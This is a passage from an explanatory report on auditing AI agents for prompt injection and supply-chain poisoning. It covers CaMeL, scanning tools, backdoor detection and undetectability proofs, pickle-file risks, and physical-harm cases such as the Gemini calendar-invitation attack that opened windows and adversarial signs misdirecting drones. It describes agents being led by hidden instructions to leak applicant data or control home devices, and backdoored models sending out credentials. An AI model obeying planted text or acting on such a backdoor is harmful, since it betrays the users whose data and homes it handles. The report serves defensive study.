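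If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the contract, the reading model may obey it and return nonsense instead of a date. The warehouse then gets a strange message, but nothing in the program sends a contract. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan made from trusted information. An email can't add a new action, but it can affect which branch of the plan runs, for example if the plan is to write to the warehouse only when the delivery is late. A parameterised query separates commands from data in a similar way.

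The fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Anna might ask the assistant to send the contract to whatever address the supplier gave in his last email. The plan then has to take the address from an email, and an attacker could supply a different one. A security policy can prevent the theft by blocking emails that would send the contract to anyone who isn't authorised to read it, but somebody at the company has to write that policy and keep it up to date.

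CaMeL also can't check whether the delivery date is true, and it trusts whatever the user types. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that an attacker could trick a user into entering a hostile prompt. It also describes side channels, which reveal a secret through a program's behaviour. For example, if a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

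Peters-Gill and colleagues also discuss a flaw in the interpreter that can leave a value labelled as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. The bug is in ordinary code and developers can fix it, but until they do, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory.

There is another gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. They hid an instruction in the database, then asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants'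 details to an outside address.

The researchers fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. They then tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate data channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests the attacks were too weak to show what the design adds for the newest models. The tests used no security policies, so they measured only the protection of the plan.

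CaMeL's loss of usefulness was much easier to see. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points, or about one extra failure in every seven or eight tasks. The separate data channel lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL, so the study is not fully independent, though a loss this large counts against the design.

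Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to finish its plan before any results are available. If Anna's supplier writes that the delivery date is in an attachment, an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already allows for it. Tallam and Miller report that the original CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They don't give the rate for the same model without CaMeL, so their figure doesn't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion. They also warn of delays, because the second model may have to read every email.

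### What Chrome has adopted

Google's Chrome browser uses part of this approach. According to Google, Chrome's planning model reads web pages to decide what to do next, so the company added a second model, the User Alignment Critic. Its design was inspired partly by CaMeL. Google Cloud says the critic examines only metadata about a proposed action and vetoes any action that doesn't fit the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model tries a new plan, and 9to5Google reports that Chrome returns control to the user after repeated failures. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to its task.

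Unlike CaMeL's planning model, Chrome's reads untrusted text. The critic can stop the resulting action, but it is also a model and can misjudge. So by October 2026 at least one mainstream product had borrowed from CaMeL, but without the fixed plan that CaMeL's guarantee depends on. Firms don't always publish this much about how their agents work, so a customer who wants the guarantee should ask the supplier whether the model that chooses the actions ever sees untrusted text.

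### Three tools for finding paths

An auditor can draw the mail assistant's 30 lines by hand, but a large agent may have hundreds of functions. Several research tools automate parts of the work.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a static analyser for agents written in Python. The analyser checks whether text that reaches a tool function can flow into a dangerous operation, such as one that runs code. It also reads configuration files, which general-purpose analysers mostly ignore, and looks for stored passwords and for tools with access to too much of the disk. On a benchmark of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose analyser, found ten and raised no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, so it may favour the kinds of flaw their analyser looks for.

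Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so developers can run it after every change. But it doesn't follow data from one function to another, and it never runs the agent. It could warn that the mail assistant's sending tool accepts any address, but it couldn't show whether an incoming email could get the model to send mail to an arbitrary one.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does run the agent, but first it turns the agent's code and settings into a graph. The points are components such as models, tools and memory, and the lines show which component calls another or passes data to it. AgentLens marks known or suspected weaknesses and the agent's own safeguards on the graph, then looks for paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations that could do damage. For each path, it writes an attack, places it in a realistic conversation and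 checks what the agent does.

In the coding agent Aider, for example, one model plans changes and another makes them. AgentLens flagged a setting that turns off a check on the first model's output before the second acts on it. The graph shows what the unchecked output can reach, a danger that someone reading only the setting's line of code might miss.

Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on five popular open-source agents. It proposed 14 paths per agent on average, about 70 in total, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. Twelve have received CVE numbers so far. Each audit took about 40 minutes. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the five agents contain, so the study can't show how many AgentLens missed.

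In another agent, Langflow, AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities, while Lv and colleagues report that Agent Audit found none. This is compatible with Agent Audit's 40 out of 42 because the two results measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted flaws that the tool located in code, while Lv and colleagues counted only those that someone had triggered in a running agent. A developer may want to repair a flaw that nobody has triggered, since adding a tool to the agent could make it reachable.

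*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data. It assumes that somebody has already planted an injection in a mailbox, document or website that the agent uses, and tries to find it. It does this by writing ordinary user requests, whereas most automated attackers write hostile text. For example, it might ask the mail assistant to list unread emails and quote the important parts, then check the agent's reasoning and tool calls for signs of a planted instruction. If it finds none, it changes the request and tries again. Once it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that source and searches the others.

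The results depended heavily on the agent's model and its defences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo's tasks and the strongest attacks, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for an automated tester that had no such guidance. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 48%, and only 30% when the PIGuard filter protected the agent. Some of that last drop occurred because the filter worked, since an injection that never reaches the model leaves few signs. PI-Hunter can point an auditor to a poisoned folder, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the folder is clean. He and colleagues haven't yet tested PI-Hunter on live systems.

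### Lost usefulness, approval fatigue and wrong answers

The most common complaint about these designs is that they make agents less useful. For example, if Anna tells the assistant to do whatever her manager asks in his last message, CaMeL's planning model can't plan the steps because it never receives the message.

The company doesn't have to apply the strictest design to every task. It could let an ordinary agent draft replies and summarise reports, and use a fixed plan only for tasks that send something outside. For the manager's message, the application could show Anna the steps it proposes and let her adopt them as her own request. A loss of 13 points would be annoying, but a leak would be worse because Anna can usually finish a failed task herself but can't recover a leaked contract.

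The main weakness of human approval is prompt fatigue. If Anna approves 30 harmless messages every working day and a hostile one turns up once a year, only about one request in 7,000 is hostile. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Neither Meta nor Tallam and Miller measure how often people approve a harmful action, so a company shouldn't assume that an approval screen always blocks a path.

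Fewer approval requests would help. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read low-risk data without approval, requiring a light confirmation for some changes within the user's own files, and saving the strongest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Chrome similarly requests approval before purchases and before the agent uses banking or medical sites, according to AINews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features With Human Oversight*. Ordinary code should build each request from the actual tool call and show the real address and attachments, because a model that has obeyed a hostile email may describe the action misleadingly. An auditor can test the approval screen on volunteers by including a few wrong addresses and counting how many they approve.

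Some firms are moving towards requiring less human approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for three of its subscription plans. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually carry out the checks its rule requires. A model doesn't get tired, but attackers can try to fool it, so the auditor would have to measure how often attackers succeed.

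The hardest objection to meet is that an agent can give a wrong answer, such as a false delivery date or bank account, while every tool call stays within its permissions. CaMeL would pass the false value as data, and Meta states that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. Tallam and Miller propose scanning answers for suspicious links and contradictions before the user sees them, but a plausible sentence with a false account number contains neither.

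Where a wrong answer would do the most damage, the company can have ordinary code check the answer against a record that outsiders can't edit. For example, before the assistant shows Anna a supplier's bank account number, the application could compare it with the one in the finance department's system and warn her if they differ. This works only for facts the company already holds. The finance system has no entry for a new supplier and no record of a supplier's changed delivery date, so in those cases Anna would have to telephone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

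## Auditing for poisoning

A path audit traces what a hostile email could do when it arrives. Poisoning may have happened a year before the audit, at a supplier's supplier, and the text that did the damage may no longer exist. The auditor therefore needs records of where each part of the product came from and who has changed it, as well as tests of what the product does now.

Tests alone are weak evidence that a model is clean, because backdoored models pass standard safety evaluations, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Many language models have a vocabulary of over 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, so a tester is very unlikely to type the right one by chance. Even a tester who sets off the backdoor may not notice. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a poisoned agent that gives the user the same reply with or without the trigger,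 but when triggered also makes a tool call that sends out credentials.

### Where the training data came from

The supply chain starts with data. A provenance record lists the sources of a dataset, when the developer collected them and what the developer filtered out or changed. It can also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* (2025) extends a method for signing models to datasets, so that a developer can later prove nobody has altered the data.

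If a website turns out to have hosted poisoned pages in May, the developer can use these records to find which datasets include those pages and which models were trained on those datasets. But the records can't show that a page was harmless when the developer collected it. If an attacker published 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to poison the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's website would appear in the records as an ordinary source.

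In ordinary software, a lock file lists the exact version of every package a program uses, usually with its hash. It might list a few hundred packages, each with a publisher, whereas a web crawl used as training data contains billions of pages that nobody has reviewed. Reviewing a sample works only for small datasets. If 250 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. If 250 of 100 million web pages are poisoned, the chance with a sample of the same size is about 0.25%.

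Large firms disclose little about how they audit their own training data. Google and NVIDIA have explained how to sign a finished model, and Microsoft how to scan open models for backdoors. None of this work shows how much of a commercial training set a firm can trace to its source, or how many suspicious documents the firm has removed. A company that rents a model can at least ask for those figures, and ask the supplier to promise to tell customers if it later finds poisoned data.

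### Signed models and component inventories

A digital signature protects a finished model on its way to the customer. The developer's software computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key. The customer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has altered or swapped a file, the check fails. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that does this for models of any format or size. NVIDIA provides signatures for models in its catalogue. It compares the check to the way pip, the standard installer for Python packages, can verify that a download matches an expected hash.

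Google says a signature lets users verify that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". If the developers trained it on poisoned data, the signature is still valid. Someone who steals the private key can also sign a malicious model, much as the LiteLLM attackers used stolen passwords to publish under the project's name. A signature gives no direct protection to a company that rents its model, because the company never receives a file to check.

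A component inventory, known in ordinary software as a software bill of materials, lists everything a product contains. For the mail assistant, it should include the model and its version, any model it was built from, the fine-tuning data, the tools and the software packages. When someone else discovers a bad component, the company can quickly check whether its product contains it, though the inventory doesn't detect poisoning itself. The list has to include indirect dependencies, like the copy of LiteLLM that FutureSearch's engineer received through a plugin. It will miss whatever a supplier leaves out, such as an earlier model that the supplier fine-tuned. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security coalition CoSAI, recommends building on signatures to create tamper-proof records about models, which would make it easier to trace such an omission to whoever signed the record.

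### Model files that run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as weights. Pickle, a Python format for saving objects, stores steps for rebuilding them, and those steps can call functions. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's commands as soon as someone loads it.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Safer formats such as Safetensors store only data.

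Scanners read a pickle file without loading it and flag suspicious function calls, as a malware scanner does with a software package. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
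| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read, so ModelScan's true coverage is worse than its 8.4% suggests. The older scanners mostly judge a file by the names of the functions it calls, but harmless models often need the same functions as attacks. DITTO follows the file's steps without executing them and asks a language model whether the file's use of each function looks legitimate. Its results are impressive, but its developers also built the benchmark. The results also depend on the judging model, and a version with GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Like other judging models, DITTO's is open to prompt injection, although it caught the one attempt its developers describe.

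An auditor should also check whether a scanner has read a file at all. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that one scanner built into Hugging Face detected none of the malicious test files because it didn't classify any of them as pickle files. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) had already found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in unsafe formats, mainly because it covered only pickle.

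A company can avoid much of this work by accepting only formats that store data and no code. It can also use a loader that allows only approved functions, although one such loader blocked 51 of 252 harmless models. Neither measure checks what the weights do, so a file that is safe to load can still contain a backdoored model.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In an ordinary package, a backdoor is code that a reviewer can read and compare with the public source. A model's backdoor is spread through its weights, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour or from patterns in the weights. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger.

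The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. It gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets the model continue from there under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often respond with examples from the data that poisoned them. Among models that the researchers had trained to produce a fixed sentence, 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

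The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers and scores each one:

`L(x) = average over p of [ γ·A(x,p) + δ·H(x,p) + ζ·D(x,p) ]`

Here `x` is a candidate, `p` is an ordinary prompt that follows it, and `γ`, `δ` and `ζ` are weights that the researchers chose. The score combines three signals:

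- `A` measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt. Poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so `A` is low.
- `H` measures entropy, or how unpredictable the output is. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes the output almost certain.
- `D` measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate comes first. A real trigger makes that answer improbable.

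A low total is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tries them on ordinary prompts. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, it checks whether the answers to unrelated questions become much more alike. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

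Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed some because it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text, and others because the trigger wasn't among the ten best candidates.

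It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 21%. On a site with a million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a supplier's service, so the company with the mail assistant can't use it, though the supplier could. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also process images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase.

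The scanner also needs some knowledge of the harmful behaviour, despite the claim that it needs none. The search for candidates doesn't depend much on this knowledge, but the final check does. The researchers used one check for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. An auditor looking for a backdoor that leaks contracts would have to write a third, perhaps one that counts unexpected tool calls.

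An outside test raises doubts about the memorisation step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the step on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The researchers used a single sampling setting and didn't run the full scanner on these outputs, so this is weaker evidence than a failed scan, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning may leak much less often than a fixed phrase.

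Other methods have similar gaps. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful action, could recover triggers defined by meaning in toy models but not in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that reads the weights without running the model. The detector found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it.

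A backdoor may be easier to catch as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal state distinguished harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled experiments. A supplier could run such a classifier while customers use the model, but it would protect customers only if it stopped the harmful action in time.

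### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners could close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would evade all of them. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

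They define a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test gives nearly the same results on honest and backdoored models:

`| P[T(h) = flag] − P[T(h*) = flag] | ≤ ε`

Here `T` is the test, `h` is an honestly trained model, `h*` is a backdoored one, and `ε` is negligibly small. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If such a test flagged 90% of these backdoored models, it would also flag about 90% of the honest ones.

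The assumptions depend on what the auditor can see. If the auditor has black-box access, and so can only send inputs and read outputs, the dishonest firm can add a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the auditor will never find an input that sets off the backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this result requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

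With white-box access, the auditor also sees the weights and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the training data. Even then, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, a backdoor can be undetectable in two simple kinds of model. One proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, and the other makes a similar assumption about sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. In both cases, the firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

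These white-box proofs don't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left the question open for general models. Researchers later extended the result to language models with a technique for scrambling programs, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes it as far from practical.

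The result also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Someone who only plants poisoned web pages doesn't control the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning the data would leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026) makes a related argument in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* about attackers who can affect training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. But an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no labelled examples of its trigger, so the argument is more useful after an attack than before one.

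The 2022 theorem doesn't show how often suppliers plant backdoors or how well real attackers hide them. It also covers only tests of the model, so an investigator might still find the secret key or a record of the tampering. A dishonest supplier is a serious threat to the mail assistant with or without a backdoor, because the supplier already receives every email the model reads. The theorem matters more to a company that runs a stranger's model on its own computers and expects a scan to make the model safe.

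### Documents, tool descriptions and memories

The last part of the supply chain is the text that the product stores while people use it. For the shared folder, the auditor can list changes by outsiders from the version history and check any bank accounts in them against the finance department's records. An auditor of an ordinary database would review its change log in the same way. Such a review can reveal an unauthorised edit, but it may miss a false document from a supplier who is allowed to upload files.

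The company can save a hash of each approved tool description and refuse to load a changed one until someone has read the changes. Careful developers review package updates in much the same way. This check would have missed postmark-mcp, which stole emails through a change in its code, so the company also has to pin the version of the tool's code.

Memory is harder to review because the assistant writes the entries itself. Each entry needs a record of which session created it and what the assistant had read by then. The auditor can use these records to pick out entries from sessions that included outside text and ask Anna whether she wants, say, every contract copied to a particular address. The auditor can also search the entries by subject, such as payments or recipients, since they may not contain the attacker's original wording. To test a suspicious entry, the auditor can run the same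 request several times each with and without it and compare the tool calls.

The nearest equivalent in ordinary security to reviewing an AI product's memory for false notes is searching a computer after a break-in for programs that the intruder set to start automatically. Both searches can miss something that acts only under conditions the investigator didn't try. To measure how well the memory review works, a second auditor could plant ten harmless false notes in a test account and count how many the reviewer finds.

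### Repairing a poisoned product

The right repair depends on what the attacker corrupted and how much the company knows about it:

| Repair | What it requires | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad record | The auditor has identified it | Copies, and later entries based on it |
| Restore an earlier memory | A saved copy from before the attack | The email that planted the entry, which the assistant may read again |
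| Train the model further | Access to the weights or the supplier's help | The backdoor, perhaps in a form that is harder to detect |
| Train the model again from the start | Poison-free data and a very large budget | Poison that nobody found in the data |
| Replace the model | A supplier or publisher the company trusts | The same backdoor, if both models share an ancestor or poisoned data |

Deleting a single note is quick and loses nothing useful, so it is a good choice when the records show everything that came from the note. If they don't, restoring the memory from an earlier copy is safer. In Anna's case, the company would use a copy from before the hostile email in March, and she would lose any genuine notes the assistant had saved since. The email still needs a separate fix, and the retest should repeat the April request in a new session.

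Further training is a poor way to repair a backdoored model when nobody knows the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors and one made them harder to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive ordinary further training. More specialised methods look better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one such method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to output its trigger, which developers could then use in tests.

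It is sometimes possible to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this can work when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function `f` of the input, such as a price that is always three times the weight. The user can then pick a random number `r` and calculate:

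`f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)`

The model receives only `x + r` and `r`, so a trigger that an attacker put in `x` is very unlikely to reach it. There is no known comparable formula for answering an email correctly.

AI News says the main option for a downloaded model that a scanner has flagged is to discard it. That is sensible if a similar model is available, since a false alarm then wastes only the time needed to switch. The component inventory should show whether the replacement comes from the same earlier model as the flagged one. If the company can't replace the model immediately, it can remove the assistant's email-sending tool in the meantime, so that a trigger can't make the assistant email anyone a contract.

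## How separating software from hardware changes severity

A hostile email can make the mail assistant leak a contract, but it can't physically injure anyone. If the same model also controlled a boiler or a warehouse robot, a similar email might make the model burn someone or run someone over. The severity of a flaw in a model therefore depends partly on which machines the model can reach and how closely the software is tied to them.

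Software is decoupled from hardware when people can copy, change or replace either without the other. In an old washing machine, by contrast, a motor turns a timer drum whose bumps close switches in a fixed order, so changing the program means changing the drum. This prevents anyone from hacking the machine from another country, but also from repairing a thousand of them overnight.

### Five kinds of decoupling

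A general-purpose computer runs whatever program its owner loads, so a program written once can run on millions of machines. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a whole computer. One server can run dozens of virtual machines, and an operator can copy them, move them to another server or delete them without changing the hardware.

In a software-defined vehicle, a few computers run functions that once needed their own electronics and wiring. The manufacturer can change those functions after the sale through an over-the-air update, which the car downloads wirelessly.

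A cloud-served model runs in its supplier's data centre. Devices such as phones, speakers and robots send it text or pictures and act on the reply, so thousands of unrelated products can use the same weights. The mail assistant uses such a model.

The newest example of separating software from hardware is a single AI model that can control many kinds of robot. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security, describes how early industrial robots repeated programmed movements and later ones planned their movements with mathematical models of their joints and surroundings. Some recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a request in ordinary language into movements. Developers train some of these models on recordings from several types of robot, so the same weights can drive an arm on a bench or a humanoid. The separation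 is incomplete, because each body still needs its own control software to turn the model's output into motor commands.

| Arrangement | What shares a flaw | Usual repair | Direct physical harm | Safeguard outside the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computer | Every machine that runs the program | Each owner installs an update | Usually none | Usually none |
| Virtual machine | Every copy made from the same image | The operator replaces the copies | Usually none | None, since the barrier between copies is mostly software |
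| Software-defined vehicle | Every car with that version | An over-the-air update or a visit to a dealer | A crash | Whatever mechanical controls remain |
| Cloud-served model | Every product that uses the model | The supplier changes its service | Depends on the connected devices | Whatever those devices have |
| Shared robot model | Every robot that runs those weights | Each operator installs new weights | An injury | Speed limiters and emergency stops, if fitted |

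Separating software from hardware can affect the severity of a flaw in four ways. It changes how many devices share the flaw and how long repairs take. It can also let the flaw affect machines that can hurt people, and remove a physical safeguard that worked regardless of the software. A product can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another. A CVSS base score does not account for the number of devices or the time to repair.

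### Arguments in both directions

People who think separating software from hardware lowers severity can give three reasons. A supplier can fix one service and protect every customer at once. An operator can confine a program to a virtual machine and delete it if something goes wrong. And a model that only produces text has no direct power over machines.

Separating software from hardware can also make a flaw more severe. Because products share software, one flaw can appear in many of them, including some that the model's developer has never heard of. Text can still reach physical devices if an application turns it into commands. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

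Each of these claims is true of some products. The history of ordinary software shows where several of them fail.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or aim a beam roughly 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only if a turntable had moved the target into place.

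The Therac-20, an older radiation therapy machine, had a hardware interlock and independent circuits that monitored the beam. A hardware interlock is a physical device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. The Therac-25 left most of these checks to software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three of them died.

One fault appeared when an operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The magnets took about eight seconds to set, and part of the software missed a correction finished within that time. The machine then delivered the wrong treatment while the screen showed the right one. A physicist in Chicago later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses because the hardware stopped the beam.

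The interlocks that protected patients also hid the fault. Years of safe treatment on the Therac-20 were evidence about the software and interlocks together, but little evidence of how the software would behave alone. An auditor should be equally careful if a robot model earned its good record on machines with physical speed limiters and the company plans to install it on machines without them.

In the Therac-25, the loss of independent safeguards was enough to turn a software fault that blew fuses into one that killed people. The number of devices had little to do with the severity, since only eleven were in use, and no attacker was involved.

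### Repairing the Jeep and the CrowdStrike update

In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist drove it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system, which had a mobile connection. That system wasn't supposed to send commands to the engine or brakes, and a separate chip separated them. The researchers rewrote the chip's software and could then disable the accelerator from miles away. The barrier failed because an attacker could change it with software. Virtual machines have had similar failures, such as VENOM, a flaw disclosed the same year that could let an attacker break out of one virtual machine and reach others on the same server.

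Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile carrier blocked the traffic that the attack needed, which protected the cars within days without anyone touching them. Correcting the software took longer. Although an attack could spread over a network, the full repair couldn't be delivered that way, so owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

An over-the-air update would have been quicker, but it can also spread a mistake quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

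Fixing software centrally therefore lowers severity only if the broken device can still receive the fix. Sending each update to a small group of machines first also helps, because a defect then reaches thousands of them instead of millions.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

A cloud-served model cannot act on the physical world by itself, but an application can connect it to devices in a house. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated the possible consequences with Google's Gemini assistant, using their own accounts and recording the results on video.

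The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, a calendar agent read the title and passed it to the main model. The instructions told the model to wait for an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. When the victim replied this way, the main model called the agent that controls home devices, and that agent opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

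Google had isolated the agents from each other. Each kept its context private, and only the main model could start another agent. But the main model had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the question, so the hostile text reached it through that output. The isolation therefore didn't stop the attacker from influencing the one component that could start other agents.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored the likelihood of an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the expertise and equipment it needs, and took the average. For impact, they used the worst of four categories: safety, privacy, money and disruption. They rated the open windows a critical risk and the boiler a high one. The windows were critical because of privacy, since someone could photograph the victim at home. Their safety risk, from burglary,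 was rated one level lower.

These scores estimate how easy the attack is to attempt. The study's account of the home attacks doesn't include a success rate, so readers can't tell from it how often an invitation would open a window.

The researchers then estimated the risk with five kinds of defence in place. The likelihood fell to 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold for moderately likely, and the risk from the windows fell from critical to medium. One more point on any factor would have raised the risk to high. The estimate also assumes that an attacker would need specialist knowledge and a cluster of powerful processors. That assumption may be optimistic, since people beat every challenge in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

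The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. By late June, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. These changes didn't require home visits or new boilers, because a central repair can reach every user. Such a repair can still take time to arrive, as four months passed between the report and Google's statement.

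### Signs that misdirect drones and cars

Robots also take in text through their cameras. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could misdirect drones and vehicles by displaying a sign. They assumed the attacker couldn't touch the robot or its software, but knew its general task and the standing instructions in its prompt.

A sign has to work from many angles, because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. The search therefore looks for the design that succeeds on the most images:

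`π* = argmax_π Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]`

Here `I_i` is an image, `π` is the sign's wording and colours, and `g` adds the sign to the image. The model `f` receives the altered image and its usual prompt `p`. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives the answer `y_i` that the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.

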